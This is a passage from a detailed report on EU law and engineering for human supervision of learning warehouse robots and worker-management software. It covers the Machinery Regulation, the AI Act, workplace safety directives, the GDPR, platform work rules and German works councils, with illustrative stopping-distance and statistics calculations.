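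The Act also leaves open what supervision means when events are too fast for a person. A robot travelling at 1 metre per second covers the last metre before a picker in one second, which is too little time for a supervisor to read an alert, understand it and press a button. Supervision can then be effective only over longer periods, with supervisors noticing that robots have begun to take corners faster and withdrawing them before someone is hurt. AESIA's guide says that people often cannot intervene in every decision a system makes, and that doing so may not even be desirable. It distinguishes this from the ability to intervene during the system's life cycle and monitor its operation, and from the broader power to decide when and how to use the system. As a rule of thumb, it says that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise, the more demanding the checks and governance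 must be. For collisions, that means relying more on testing before the sale and on fixed speed limits.

### What the delegated acts would have to add

The table compares Annex III, as it will apply from January 2027, with the AI Act. The last column shows what the Commission would have to add for robots with high-risk AI. It also draws on Articles 12, 13 and 19 of the Act, which deal with logs and instructions.

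| The supervisor's need | Annex III of the Machinery Regulation | AI Act | What is missing from Annex III |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand | Instructions on use, remaining risks and, if necessary, training; self-evolving machines communicate planned actions | Capacities and limitations; correct interpretation of outputs | The model's accuracy and known weaknesses |
| Monitor | Full view and alerts, only for autonomous mobile machinery | Duly monitor operation; detect anomalies and unexpected performance | The same for fixed arms; signs of slow decline |
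| Correct | Possible at all times, for self-evolving machines | Address anomalies and intervene | Who can correct, and how; frozen models |
| Stop | Normal and emergency stop; remote stop for mobile robots | Stop button or similar, ending in a safe state | Very little |
| Override | Remote supervisors can only stop, start or move the machine to safety | Disregard, override or reverse outputs, or not use the system | A version of this power that is safe for machines |
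| Awareness of over-reliance | Nothing specific | Remain aware of automation bias | The whole requirement |
| Records | Software versions for five years; safety decisions for one year; only for authorities | Automatic logs that also help deployers monitor; providers keep those under their control for at least six months | Logs that the employer can use |

Stopping the machine is the easiest part, because machinery law has covered it for decades, in more detail than the AI Act does. Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires records to be kept longer than the Act's minimum, but lets fewer people benefit from them. The Commission would mainly have to give the logs a second purpose, so that an employer can see how many times last month a robot braked late.

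The power to override is the hardest part. Article 14 was written for all kinds of high-risk AI, including software that recommends whom to hire, where a manager's ability to overrule the software is an important safeguard. But a supervisor who overrules a robot's protective stop removes a safeguard from someone else. Copying the power into Annex III would also contradict section 3.2.4, which limits remote orders to stopping, starting and moving to safety. The Commission could resolve this by letting supervisors override the model only to make the machine more cautious. For example, a supervisor could treat an aisle as occupied when the detector reports it empty, but not the reverse.

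Annex III does not mention automation bias. Its rules against lengthy concentration and overload help a tired supervisor, but not an alert one who trusts the robot after seeing it stop correctly 5,000 times. A warning in the manual would be an easy way to comply, but probably a useless one. It would be better to require manufacturers to test whether real supervisors notice faults, and to change the interface if they don't.

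The Commission can improve on its first acts later, because the European Union's July amendment lets it adopt them for five years from 27 July 2026. That power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the extension. EUROGIP points out that how well the new system works will depend on what the acts contain and how well they fit the specific nature of machines. An act that faithfully copied Article 14 could satisfy the amendment's wording and still leave a manufacturer unsure what to build.

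### Standards and guides

The main technical standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its application and the surrounding cell. The new edition includes most of the earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, including the method of limiting the force and pressure of contact.

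ISO 10218 helps with stopping, speed limits and distance from people. It helps less with a model that learns, because its tests rely on the safety functions staying the same over time. It also concerns industrial robots, so the mobile base of a picking robot needs a second standard, ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks. A manufacturer that combines an arm and a mobile base has to cover the hazards that neither standard fully addresses, such as the arm reaching out while the base is turning.

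A manufacturer that follows a standard is presumed to comply with a law only if the Official Journal cites the European version of the standard under that law. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) changed the list for the old Directive on 4 September 2026. For the Machinery Regulation, the Commission wants to carry over most existing standards. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report from CECE, the construction equipment industry's association, describes a separate check for gaps on new subjects such as AI-based safety functions and autonomous behaviour. Where the Commission finds a gap, it will cite the standard with a restriction. A robot maker might therefore be able to rely on ISO 10218 for the emergency stop but not for a self-learning person detector. Before signing the declaration of conformity, the manufacturer has to check which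 edition the list cites and any restrictions on it.

CEN and CENELEC originally planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, and AESIA's guide still refers to it under that title. The draft now has three parts. Part 1 deals only with logging, and its new version went to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 (CEN, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). Part 2 covers transparency (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*), and Part 3 covers human oversight, so engineers will not find supervision rules in the current prEN 18229-1.

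Part 3, prEN 18229-3, comes closest to specifying what "effectively" requires. The draft, which the German standards body published as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has separate clauses on the time available to react, on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and on overload. It divides oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. These fit a robot fleet well. An engineer can review last week's braking data, a supervisor can respond to alerts, and continuous monitoring can be reserved for the first days after a new release. The draft also has clauses on testing for automation bias and on limiting the residual risk that a provider may leave for the deployer to address.

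Germany's public enquiry on the draft standard ended on 7 October 2026, according to DIN. The comments may still change the text, and a draft gives no presumption of compliance. The final version would be written for the AI Act, although the interim rule for machinery may let manufacturers rely on it. The standard covers all sectors, so it is unlikely to specify distances or stopping times for robots.

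Of two related international drafts, one gives guidance on human oversight of AI systems and the other defines what an AI system's log should contain. The German enquiry on the oversight draft ended in February 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025). CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025) lists June 2027 as the publication date of the logging draft, more than a year before the delegated acts have to apply.

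AESIA's guide is free and available now, but it is not binding. It dates from December 2025, before the July amendment, and explains Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using a system that grants public aid and a smart insulin pump as examples. The pump is more useful to machine makers because its errors injure people physically and quickly. The guide's measures include a "forced error" to keep supervisors aware that the system can make mistakes. For robots, the safe equivalent would be a fault simulated only on the supervisor's screen.

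The Commission's guide to the Machinery Regulation is unfinished. Its expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, according to IBF Solutions, including one that covers protection against corruption and parts of section 1.2.1. In October, the editorial group had not yet fully approved the drafts on AI-based safety functions, and the explanations of autonomous mobile machines were still in progress. These two subjects matter most for supervision. With less than seven weeks before the regulation applies, manufacturers have to interpret sections 1.2.1 and 3.2.4 largely by themselves.

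### The warehouse robot

After an update, a robot in the invented warehouse rounds the end of an aisle faster than before and knocks down a picker while the supervisor is dealing with a jammed gripper on another robot. Suppose the manufacturer placed the robot on the market in spring 2027.

The first question under Annex III is whether the robot should have been able to take the corner that fast. The manufacturer planned the updates from the start, so its risk assessment should have covered the fastest cornering speed that an update could produce. A fixed limit of, say, 0.5 metres per second at aisle ends would have applied to both version 8 and version 9. If there was no such limit, the supervisor's attention is secondary, because the manufacturer relied on a person to prevent something it could have prevented by design.

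The supervisor should have been able to find out that the robot had new software, because the robot must identify its safety software at any time. Annex III does not require the screen to show that the software has changed or to compare the new version's behaviour with the old one's. The supervisory function must raise an alert in a dangerous situation, but a robot that corners faster within its permitted limits may not trigger one. Requirements modelled on Article 14 would place a stronger duty on the manufacturer, since supervisors must be able to detect "unexpected performance". A chart of average cornering speed by software version would probably have shown the faster cornering within an hour.

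The jam also matters because section 1.6.4 requires manufacturers to limit the need for operators to intervene. A gripper that jams ten times a shift is a safety problem even if nobody gets hurt clearing it, because it keeps the supervisor away from the other robots. Using one control position has to block the others, except for stop controls, so the jammed robot's remote start control must be disabled while the supervisor works at the robot. The supervisor could still have carried a tablet showing alerts from the rest of the fleet. But the supervisory function was active throughout, with the screen on and the connection working, so section 3.2.4 did not require the other robots to stop.

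The picker is not an operator, so the manufacturer had no express duty to make the robot show her its planned path. It did have to adapt the robot's protection against contact to a space shared by robots and people, and a light on the floor ahead of the robot is an obvious way to do that at a blind corner. The light costs little and would have warned her before either the detector or the supervisor could react.

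How much an investigator can reconstruct depends on how "self-evolving" is read, because the developer updates the control model periodically but the model does not change between releases. Under the broad reading, the term covers this model, and the robot must store data on its safety-related decisions for a year, so the authority can find out whether the detector detected the picker. Under the narrow reading, the robot only has to log its software versions and any interference with them. The authority could then establish that version 9 was running, but might have to rely on the memories of the picker and the supervisor for the rest. A manufacturer that records the decisions anyway, together with the alerts and the supervisor's commands, can show what its robot did, but it also creates evidence against itself if the detector was at fault.

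## What must the employer do to supervise the machine?

A supervision screen is useful only if the supervisor understands the robots, has time to watch them and has the authority to stop them. The employer must choose a suitable person and provide that time and authority. No EU law fixes how many supervisors a fleet needs. The duty to provide supervisors comes mainly from two workplace safety directives that cover every machine, whether it learns or not. The AI Act and data protection law add duties when software also directs or assesses the workers.

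### What safety law requires for every machine

Directive 89/391/EEC, the Framework Directive, contains the general rules on safety at work (EUR-Lex, *Council Directive of 12 June 1989 on the introduction of measures*, 1989, consolidated version). The employer must ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". It remains responsible even if it hires an outside safety service or workers neglect their own duties, such as the duty to leave safety devices in place.

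Article 6 lists general principles of prevention, starting with avoiding risks, then assessing those that remain and combating them at source, and ending with giving instructions to workers. In the warehouse, the employer should therefore first ask whether robots and pickers need to be in the same aisle at the same time. If they do, the employer can widen the aisle, lower the speed limit or ban robots from blind corners. A supervisor at a screen cannot remove any of these hazards, so supervision belongs near the end of the list, as it does for the manufacturer.

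Directive 2009/104/EC, the Work Equipment Directive, requires employers to take every measure to ensure that their machines are safe, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Minimum health and safety standards while using work equipment*. They must choose equipment that suits the workplace and keep it compliant throughout its working life. If a machine's safety depends on how it is installed, a competent person must inspect it before first use.

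Annex II of that directive requires employers to keep workers on foot out of the area where self-propelled equipment operates. If the work can be done properly only with people on foot present, the employer must take measures to prevent injuries. The rule dates from the 1990s and was aimed at forklifts and similar vehicles, but a mobile picking robot also moves under its own power. The rule fits shared workspaces badly because it makes separation the default, whereas the Machinery Regulation accepts that robots and people share a space. An employer that mixes them should therefore be able to explain why separate aisles or shifts would not work, even if it considers the robots safe.

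### The people around the robot

Before giving someone a task, the employer must consider whether that person can do it safely. For a supervisor, this includes her eyesight, her language skills and how many other tasks she has. Each worker must also receive safety training when hired, when changing jobs, and when the employer introduces or changes equipment or introduces new technology. The training takes place during working hours, and the employer pays for it. It must take account of "new or changed risks", so if a software release makes robots corner faster, workers need a briefing before the next shift, even though the robots look the same.

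Other workers need training too. A picker has to know what the lamp on the robot means, where the stop button is and how to report a near miss. If she comes from a temporary work agency, the warehouse must tell the agency about the risks and make sure she has received instructions. The workers concerned must also be able to understand the instructions for work equipment, according to the text on EU Monitor, a site that follows EU legislation.

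Workers facing "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger" may leave their workstation, and the employer may not penalise them for it. A robot that has just driven into a shelf without braking probably poses such a danger, but one that passes uncomfortably close probably does not. National law can be more generous. In France, the worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the danger is serious and imminent.

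The directive also protects a worker who acts to avert serious and imminent danger. If she cannot reach her superior, she must be able to take appropriate steps, such as pressing the emergency stop. She may not be put at a disadvantage for doing so unless she was careless or negligent. An employer that pays a productivity bonus should therefore not reduce hers for the ten minutes the robots stood still.

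The protection is weaker for a supervisor who stops the fleet as a precaution, for example because the robots seem to be braking later than they did last week. There may be no imminent danger yet, but a good supervisor should intervene at this point. An employer can improve her position by formally designating her as one of the workers responsible for protection and prevention under Article 7. The employer must give designated workers enough time for their duties and may not disadvantage them for carrying out those duties.

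Finally, the employer must consult workers or their representatives about new technology and its effects on safety, in good time before introducing it. Safety representatives may see the risk assessment and the list of accidents, propose measures, and complain to the labour inspectorate. The directive does not give them a veto over the robots, although national law may give them more power.

### Keeping the risk assessment up to date

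The Framework Directive requires the employer to have a risk assessment and to adjust its measures to changing circumstances. In a 2001 judgment against Italy, the Court of Justice held that occupational risks "are not fixed once and for all" and change as working conditions and research develop. An assessment made at installation is therefore not enough for any machine. With a conventional machine, the employer usually causes the change, by moving a conveyor or adding a shift, but a learning machine can change without the employer doing anything.

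| What changes | How the employer finds out | What it should reassess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The manufacturer releases a new version | Release notes, if the contract requires them | Speeds, distances and the situations in which the robot stops |
| The model learns in use | Only by measuring the robots' behaviour | Whether the behaviour is still within the range assessed |
| The workplace: new racks, clothing or staff | It made the change itself | Situations that the training data may not include |
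| Nobody changed anything, but there was an accident or near miss | Reports and the robots' records | The assumption that failed, for all robots with the same version |

The Work Equipment Directive requires a special inspection after exceptional circumstances that could make equipment unsafe, such as modification work. Whether a software update counts is unsettled. The rule concerns deterioration, which suggests wear and damage rather than new code. But an update can change a robot's braking as much as new brakes would, so it is safer to treat any update that affects movement or detection as a modification. The employer's general duty to adapt to changing circumstances leads to much the same result.

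An employer can check how a new software version behaves in its own aisles before releasing it to the rest of the fleet. For example, it could install version 9 on two robots, run them in a closed aisle for a shift, and compare their cornering speeds and distances from a dummy with the figures for version 8. It cannot repeat the manufacturer's tests, since checking a miss rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 encounters.

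The employer can also count events such as protective stops. Suppose the fleet averaged 9 protective stops per shift under version 8. If the stops are independent of one another and nothing has changed, the chance of *k* stops in a shift is 9<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−9</sup>/*k*! (a Poisson distribution). A shift with 18 or more stops would occur about once in 190 shifts, and one with 2 or fewer about once in 160. Either result after an update is a reason to investigate. The drop may be more worrying, because although it could mean that the robots plan better, it could also mean that the detector has begun to miss people. Busy shifts also produce more stops, so the employer should compare shifts with similar traffic.

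All this requires knowing what changed in each release, but neither safety law nor the Machinery Regulation obliges the manufacturer to explain the changes to the employer. The purchase contract should therefore require release notes, notice before each update, a right to postpone it for a few days, and a way to restore the previous version. An employer that accepts automatic updates without these terms will struggle to show that its assessment covers the current version of its robots.

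### Article 26 and the software it covers

Article 26 of the AI Act makes more specific demands on deployers of high-risk AI systems. From 2 December 2027, it applies to software separate from the robot that ranks pickers or assigns them work according to their behaviour. It does not cover AI in the robot, because machinery is now in Section B of the Act's Annex I.

The deployer must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke. For ranking software, competence means knowing, for example, that the score counts a blocked aisle as slow work. Authority means that a shift leader can correct the score without asking head office. Support includes time, since someone who must check 300 scores an hour has 12 seconds for each. The deployer is free to organise its own staff, as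 long as it follows the instructions for use.

The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the authority and the provider or distributor. The deployer must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. Serious incidents include breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking that systematically puts pregnant pickers last could be one, even if nobody is hurt.

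An employer that controls the input data must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, if the scanners lose their connection in the cold store, pickers who work there will appear slow, and the employer has to correct the data or exclude that area from the ranking.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, unless other law, in particular data protection law, says otherwise. This duty is in tension with the view of the French data protection authority, CNIL, that Amazon should not have kept every detail of its pickers' work for 31 days. An employer can respect both by keeping a log of what the software decided and why, letting only the people who investigate errors see it, and deleting the second-by-second records much earlier.

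Before using the system at work, the employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. This right is weaker than the right to be consulted under safety law, because the employer may already have decided to use the system. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people must also inform those people. A breach of Article 26 can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

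Under the transitional rule in Article 111, the deployer of ranking software that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 has the duties in Article 26 only if the software's design changes significantly after that date. The Act does not specify whether retraining a model on new data changes its design. If retraining does not, a warehouse that buys its software in summer 2027 could use it for a decade without having to appoint a competent overseer under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

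### AI literacy after the July amendment

AI literacy means the skills and knowledge that let people use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. Article 4 has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of any AI system, not just high-risk ones. It originally required them to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support its development, and need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Commission must publish practical examples of compliance.

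The change makes the duty hard to breach. A deployer that offers a short course can say that it supported literacy even if half the staff learned nothing, and the Act's list of fines does not include Article 4. The change matters little for robot supervisors, because safety law still requires the employer to ensure that each worker receives adequate training. The safety directives are also the better basis for their training, since a literal reading of the Act exempts high-risk AI in machinery from Article 4. The change matters more for a manager who uses scores from ranking software that is too old for Article 26 to apply. Her training on the software depends mostly on Article 4, since a misleading score is not an obvious safety risk.

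### Machines that direct or assess workers

Annex III, point 4, of the AI Act covers high-risk software that allocates tasks based on workers' behaviour, evaluates their performance, or makes decisions affecting the terms of employment, promotion or dismissal. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 put task allocation based on responsiveness or reliability in this category, but not allocation based on neutral factors such as availability or location (Data Protection Report, 2026, a law firm's blog). A fleet system that sends the next crate to the fastest picker, rather than the nearest free one, is therefore high-risk.

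Adding a human does not change a system's classification because, according to the draft guidelines, human involvement cannot alter the purpose for which the system was made. Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, such as compiling performance records into a report for managers on a fixed date. But the exemption never covers profiling, which includes automated evaluation of a person's performance at work, so it will rarely apply to ranking software.

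Splitting the software into separate systems may not help either. According to Arthur Cox, the draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. If the detector that stops the robot passes its data to software that ranks the pickers, the Commission could regard both as one worker-management system.

A separate rule, Article 5(1)(f), has banned AI that infers workers' emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Act distinguishes emotions from physical states such as pain or fatigue, so the ban covers a robot that infers frustration from a picker's face or voice to judge her attitude, but not a camera that detects a forklift driver's drooping eyelids.

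The ban may also cover well-meant designs. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to prevent psychological stress from working with machines, and a manufacturer could try to comply by building a robot that measures stress in pickers' faces and keeps a greater distance from those who are tense. The safety exception might allow this, but the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines on prohibited practices and rejects general monitoring of stress at work. Asking the pickers whether they feel stressed is legally simpler and probably more accurate.

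### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person must also be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

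The Court of Justice interpreted the article broadly in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21) in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the probability that a woman would repay a loan, and a bank refused her the loan. The Court rejected SCHUFA's argument that the agency had merely supplied a number and the bank had made the decision. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have had to answer for the decisive step, because the bank did not know how the score was calculated and the agency did not refuse the loan.

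The same reasoning can apply at work. If a software supplier's model scores pickers and a manager dismisses the lowest five each quarter almost automatically, the score probably counts as the decision. A human signature changes that only if the person signing has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human role in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers was little more than symbolic, although Uber claimed that staff had reviewed them.

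Article 22 does not cover every automated decision. The order in which a picker receives crates rarely affects her significantly, although a pattern of heavy orders over months might, and so might a score that determines her bonus or shifts. Stopping a robot in front of her is not a decision of this kind. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the contract exception easier to use, even where a human could have made the same decision, but this is not yet law.

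### Platform workers have the clearest rights

The Platform Work Directive contains the most detailed EU rules on supervising software that manages people. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, it covers companies that provide a service at least partly by electronic means and at the recipient's request, organise individuals' paid work as an essential part of that service, and use automated monitoring or decision-making systems. An app that supplies freelance pickers at a warehouse's request can meet these criteria. A warehouse with its own pickers would not, because it sells storage and delivery rather than their work.

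Under Article 10, platforms must evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years and have enough staff to do it. The overseers need competence, training and the authority to override those decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing this job. Article 26 of the AI Act has no such protection, although an overseer who risks her job by overruling the software has little real authority. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can demand a written explanation and a review of significant decisions, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

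The directive requires platforms to assess the risks their automated systems pose to workers' safety and mental health, and prohibits using the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers. It also bans platforms from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, as Crowell & Moring's *New EU Directive Impacting Digital Platforms And Individuals Working For Them* (2025) notes. This ban goes further than the AI Act's because it has no safety exception and applies whether or not the system uses AI.

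Only four of the 27 Member States met the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Stawiska's EUobserver report, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). A Hungarian summary of the report, 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), lists them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November, according to Human Rights Watch's statement *EU* (2026).

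A Commission spokesperson confirmed that most states had not notified it of their measures, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). The Commission can now start infringement proceedings, which may end in fines. In the meantime, freelance pickers in Italy can rely on national rules that those in Germany do not yet have.

### Works councils: the German example

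Much of workers' influence over machines comes from national law, which the AI Act allows to be more favourable to workers. In Germany, employees in establishments with at least five permanent staff may elect a works council. The Works Constitution Act gives the council co-determination, a right to agree or refuse, over devices for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court has long held that this covers any device that can be used for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A robot whose cameras record identifiable pickers therefore almost always needs the council's agreement.

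The council also has a say in how the employer carries out the risk assessment and trains workers in safety. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation board with a neutral chair and equal numbers from each side. If the employer goes ahead anyway, the council can ask a labour court to stop it. The employer must inform the council in good time when it plans to use AI. Since 2021 the law has presumed that the council needs an outside expert to assess AI, and the employer pays for that expert.

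A learning machine can change after the employer and the workers' representatives have reached an agreement. Renegotiating every release would be impractical, and agreeing to "the robot system" in general would let the employer change it without limit. A works agreement can instead list the permitted data, functions and limits. An update within the list then needs only a notice, while a new function, such as timing pickers, requires new talks. The list is similar to the planned changes that a manufacturer assesses before the sale.

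These rights are strong, but many German warehouses have no works council, and in those the employer deals with individual employees who have no comparable right to refuse.

### Proposals for EU rules on algorithmic management

Algorithmic management means using software to assign, monitor or evaluate work. In December 2025, the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling on the Commission to propose a directive on this practice for all workers, not just those on platforms. Parliament wanted employers to inform and consult workers about such systems, and humans to decide on hiring, dismissal and changes in pay. It also proposed bans on processing data about workers' emotions and private conversations. The resolution does not bind employers, and the Commission may decline to propose a law if it gives reasons.

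In the same month, the Commission began consulting unions and employers' organisations on a Quality Jobs Act, and the subjects included algorithmic management. It scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Even if it meets that date, the rules are years away. The Commission proposed the Platform Work Directive in December 2021, and five years later 23 member states had still not fully put it into national law.

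Employers' organisations generally argue that the AI Act, the GDPR and safety law already cover the subject. That is a fair objection to rules that would repeat the duty to inform workers, but it is less convincing on human review and reprisals. Platform workers will have a right to a human review within two weeks, while warehouse pickers have no such general right. No EU rule protects a human overseer in a warehouse from reprisals for overruling the software. A short law that extended these two rights would fill the gap without adding much paperwork.

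### One warehouse, two versions

Suppose the warehouse is in Leipzig, employs its own pickers, has a works council and buys its robots in spring 2027. The robots might only pick, or they might also set the pickers' pace by controlling how quickly the next crate arrives.

| Duty | Robots only pick | Robots also set the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment | Collisions, falling loads, the supervisor's workload | Also fatigue, strained backs, skipped breaks and stress |
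| Supervision | Someone who can stop the fleet and has time to watch it | Also someone who can slow the pace for one picker or for all |
| Works council | Agreement on the cameras; a say in safety measures | Also agreement on collecting and using performance data |
| Data protection | Impact assessment for the cameras | Also Article 22, if the data determine pay, shifts or dismissal |
| AI Act | AI literacy for AI that is not high-risk; no Article 26 | Article 26, if the pace depends on individual behaviour and the transitional rule does not apply |

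If the robots only pick, most of the employer's duties come from safety law. In the accident where a robot hits a picker, the supervisor is clearing a jam. If grippers jam ten times in an eight-hour shift and each jam takes six minutes to clear, nobody watches the rest of the fleet for a total of one hour. An employer that knew this should have planned for it, either by putting a second person at the screen or by stopping the robots in shared aisles until the supervisor returns. It should also have known that version 9 was running and briefed the shift about it. The robot's CE mark does not cover any of these duties.

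If the robots also set the pace, their classification under the AI Act depends on how they do it. A model that sends everyone a crate every 40 seconds and evaluates no one is probably not high-risk, because it does not allocate work by individual behaviour. The Framework Directive still requires the employer to adapt work to the individual and to reduce the health effects of work at a predetermined rate. A crate every 40 seconds may be too fast for a 60-year-old picker or for anyone at the end of a night shift.

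A model that learns each picker's speed and adjusts the interval can solve that problem, but it falls under Annex III because it evaluates her behaviour. If it aims to maximise crates per hour, it will also shorten the interval whenever a picker keeps up, until she can no longer do so safely. The employer should set a minimum interval that the model cannot undercut and let pickers lengthen the interval without losing pay.

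Because the software entered service before 2 December 2027, Article 26 will apply only after a significant change in its design. Replacing the uniform pace with an individual one in 2028 would very likely be such a change. The employer would then have to assign a trained overseer, keep logs, and inform the pickers and the works council before the new pace starts.

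## How well can a person supervise a learning machine?

A robot's supervisor may have to stop it before it hits someone, notice that its behaviour has drifted, or overrule something it recommends. People are usually too slow to prevent a collision. They seldom notice gradual drift just by watching, but they can detect it with good measurements. They can overrule a recommendation, but in experiments they often overrule recommendations they should have accepted.

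### Stopping a collision

Safety engineers calculate how far a moving robot has to stay from a person. The protective separation distance is the "shortest permissible distance" between any hazardous moving part of the robot system and any person in the shared workspace, in the definition that *Safe physical HRI* (2019) quotes. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, the guidance on collaborative robots that ISO 10218 has largely absorbed. For constant speeds it is:

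*S*<sub>p</sub> = *v*<sub>h</sub>(*T*<sub>r</sub> + *T*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub>*T*<sub>r</sub> + *S*<sub>s</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>d</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

The person walks towards the robot at speed *v*<sub>h</sub> while the system reacts (*T*<sub>r</sub>) and the robot stops (*T*<sub>s</sub>). The robot keeps moving at speed *v*<sub>r</sub> until it starts to brake, and then travels the braking distance *S*<sub>s</sub>. The other terms are margins. *C* covers how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and *Z*<sub>d</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If no sensor measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, according to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021).

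Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 metre per second. Its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot takes another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the margins add up to 0.30 metres. The last column shows the same robot if a person has to notice the danger and press a button, which adds 1.0 second to the reaction time. All the values are illustrative.

| Part of the distance | Automatic stop | Person presses stop |
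| --- | --- | --- |
| Person walks towards the robot | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 1.4 = 2.24 m |
| Robot moves before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1.0 × 1.1 = 1.10 m |
| Braking distance | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.19 m | 3.79 m |

The extra second adds 2.6 metres because the person and the robot approach each other at 2.6 metres per second. A robot that had to stay 3.79 metres away from everyone could hardly share an aisle with pickers. One second is also optimistic, because it assumes that the supervisor is looking at the right robot with a hand near the button. If the supervisor needs three seconds to finish with another alert and find the right screen, the distance grows to almost 9 metres.

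Better brakes and sensors don't help much when a person has to stop the robot. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives the example of a modern cobot arm that moves at up to 5 metres per second, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops within 100 milliseconds and 5 centimetres. The arm needs 0.236 metres of separation from a person, before allowances for intrusion and for error in the person's position. A supervisor who took one second to react would add 6.6 metres to that distance, so a human stop becomes less useful as the robot gets faster.

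In applications where the robot may touch people, the designer limits the energy of the contact instead of the distance between them, a method called power and force limiting. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) describes how engineers turn the maximum permissible force on a body region into a speed limit. If the body region acts like a spring of stiffness *k*, the limit is *F*<sub>max</sub>/√(*μk*), where *μ* combines the effective masses of the robot and the body region. With a permissible force of 280 newtons, a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre and a combined mass of 8 kilograms, the robot may move at up to about 0.63 metres per second. The contact ends within a fraction of a second, too quickly for a supervisor to limit it.

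Protection against collisions therefore has to be automatic. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a typical arrangement. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops when someone enters the inner field, and in the outer field it slows down in proportion to how far the person has moved towards the inner one. If the fields end at 1.2 and 2.4 metres, the robot runs at half speed when a person is 1.8 metres away. The researchers also track where people stand over time, use this to propose a new layout of the fields, and compare it with the old one on cost, cycle time and use of space. A person can supervise that kind of change well, because there are hours or days to think about it.

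The stop button still helps when a danger lasts longer than a few seconds, such as when a robot keeps pushing a crate against a blocked door, and when the person who presses it is standing next to the machine. It also lets a supervisor take a fleet out of service before anything goes wrong.

### Noticing that behaviour has drifted

When a machine's behaviour drifts, its supervisors have plenty of time but little to see. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a pointer that moved round a dial in regular steps and to report its occasional double steps. The volunteers missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session. A supervisor who watches robots that almost always behave correctly is in a similar position for a whole shift.

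The problem gets worse as the machine improves. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, another psychologist, described what she called the ironies of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents. The more capable the system, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably, because the cases that most need a person are rare and call for familiarity and skill, and automation gives people little practice in them. Psychologists call it "learned carelessness" when people stop checking a system after relying on it for some time without bad consequences. Relying on such a system can be rational, because a supervisor who checked every movement of a robot that is right 9,999 times out of 10,000 would have no time for the jammed grippers.

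Small changes are also hard to see for statistical reasons. Suppose a robot's passing distance from people varies from one encounter to the next with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres, and a learning model reduces the average by 3 centimetres in a week. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, an analyst needs about 390 encounters from each week. A fleet produces that many quickly and a computer can compare them instantly, but a person watching a screen cannot detect the change from memory. The supervisor's job is to decide what the change means and whether the robots should stay in service.

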